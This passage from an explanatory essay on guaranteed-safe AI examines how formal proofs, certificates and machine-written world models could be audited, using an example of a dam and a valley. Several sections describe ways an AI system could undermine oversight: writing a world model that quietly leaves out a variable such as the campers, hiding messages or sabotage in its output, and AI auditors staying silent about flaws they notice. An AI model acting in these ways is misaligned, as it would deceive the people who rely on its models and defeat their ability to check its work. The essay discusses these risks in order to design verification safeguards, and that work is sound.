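Formal statements are also harder to read than they look. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal rules for an agent in a capture-the-flag game and asked them to judge whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They were too ready to accept rules that didn't work, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. The rules were specifications, not world models, but there is little reason to expect people to do better with a world model that covers a whole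 valley.

The evidence is more encouraging when reviewers search for faults instead of only judging what they are shown. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the unverified software around the verified parts. Outsiders who were free to look anywhere could therefore find where the models were wrong.

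ARIA hopes that better tools will help. Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's thesis calls for software that directs reviewers' attention to the decisions that matter most and records where each choice came from, so that a small human team can steer and audit a much larger number of AI agents. So far this is a plan, with no results showing that it works. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Certificates for outsiders

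Rivals make good auditors because they want to find mistakes. The farmers below the dam would examine a model commissioned by the householders more carefully than the householders would. Dalrymple and colleagues think certificates could help hostile states cooperate, as verification did under nuclear treaties, because each side can check a proof without trusting the other.

Dickson replies that checking the proof is easier than checking that the real system matches it. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make certain sequences. The buyer's machine might still have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door that the proof doesn't account for. With a chatbot, she can't inspect anything, because the system runs on someone else's computers. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely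 to accept.

Ammann treats this as an open problem in her thesis, because a proof has little use unless other people are willing to rely on it. She points to several existing techniques that might help, including *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. A valid signature from such a machine would be evidence that it is still the certified one.

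These techniques connect a certificate to a machine, but not to the environment where the machine operates. Secrecy could also make the world model harder to audit. A company might reasonably use a zero-knowledge proof to keep its controller's code secret. If it hides the world model as well, outsiders learn only that the controller is safe under assumptions they can't see. So the model and the specification would have to be public, or at least open to an auditor the other parties trust, even if the controller is secret.

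### When an AI system wrote the model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will have to learn or write the world models for very complex settings, perhaps by having language models write probabilistic programs. The machine that produces a world model could then be more capable than anyone who audits the model.

It hardly matters who wrote a proof, because a small program can check it. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple said that such a checker is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. World models have no equivalent checker, since a model of the valley can be tested completely only against the valley itself.

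Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the proof-writing AI less dangerous by training it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows almost nothing about the outside world. This can't work for an AI that writes world models, because that job requires knowledge of the outside world.

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI include two checks on machine-written models. Reviewers can test whether the system gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept, and they can require that a model change little when translated into ordinary language and back. Both checks would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest system could follow accepted science where it exists and leave out a variable elsewhere. The translation check would miss the omission because the incomplete model would still translate accurately.

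Ammann discusses a related worry, that an AI system could hide messages or sabotage in the details of its output. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is both correct and the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. If this is too strict, the verifier can instead limit how much choice the system has. This remedy works poorly for world models, because many different models usually fit the same data. If 1,024 models pass every check, the model's author still has 10 bits of freedom, and one of those models may omit the campers.

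Other AI systems could audit the world model. If each of three auditors has a 10% chance of missing an omission, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But auditors trained on the same data are likely to miss the same things, so three may be little better than one. The auditors might also have reasons not to report what they find. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can speed up this work without anyone trusting it blindly, but it lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

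Still, an untrusted auditor can be useful, because a missing variable is hard to find but often easy to confirm. If an AI system reports that people camp on the riverbed, an engineer can go and look. If the auditors report nothing, she can't tell whether the model is complete, they all overlooked the campers, or one of them noticed the campers and didn't report them.
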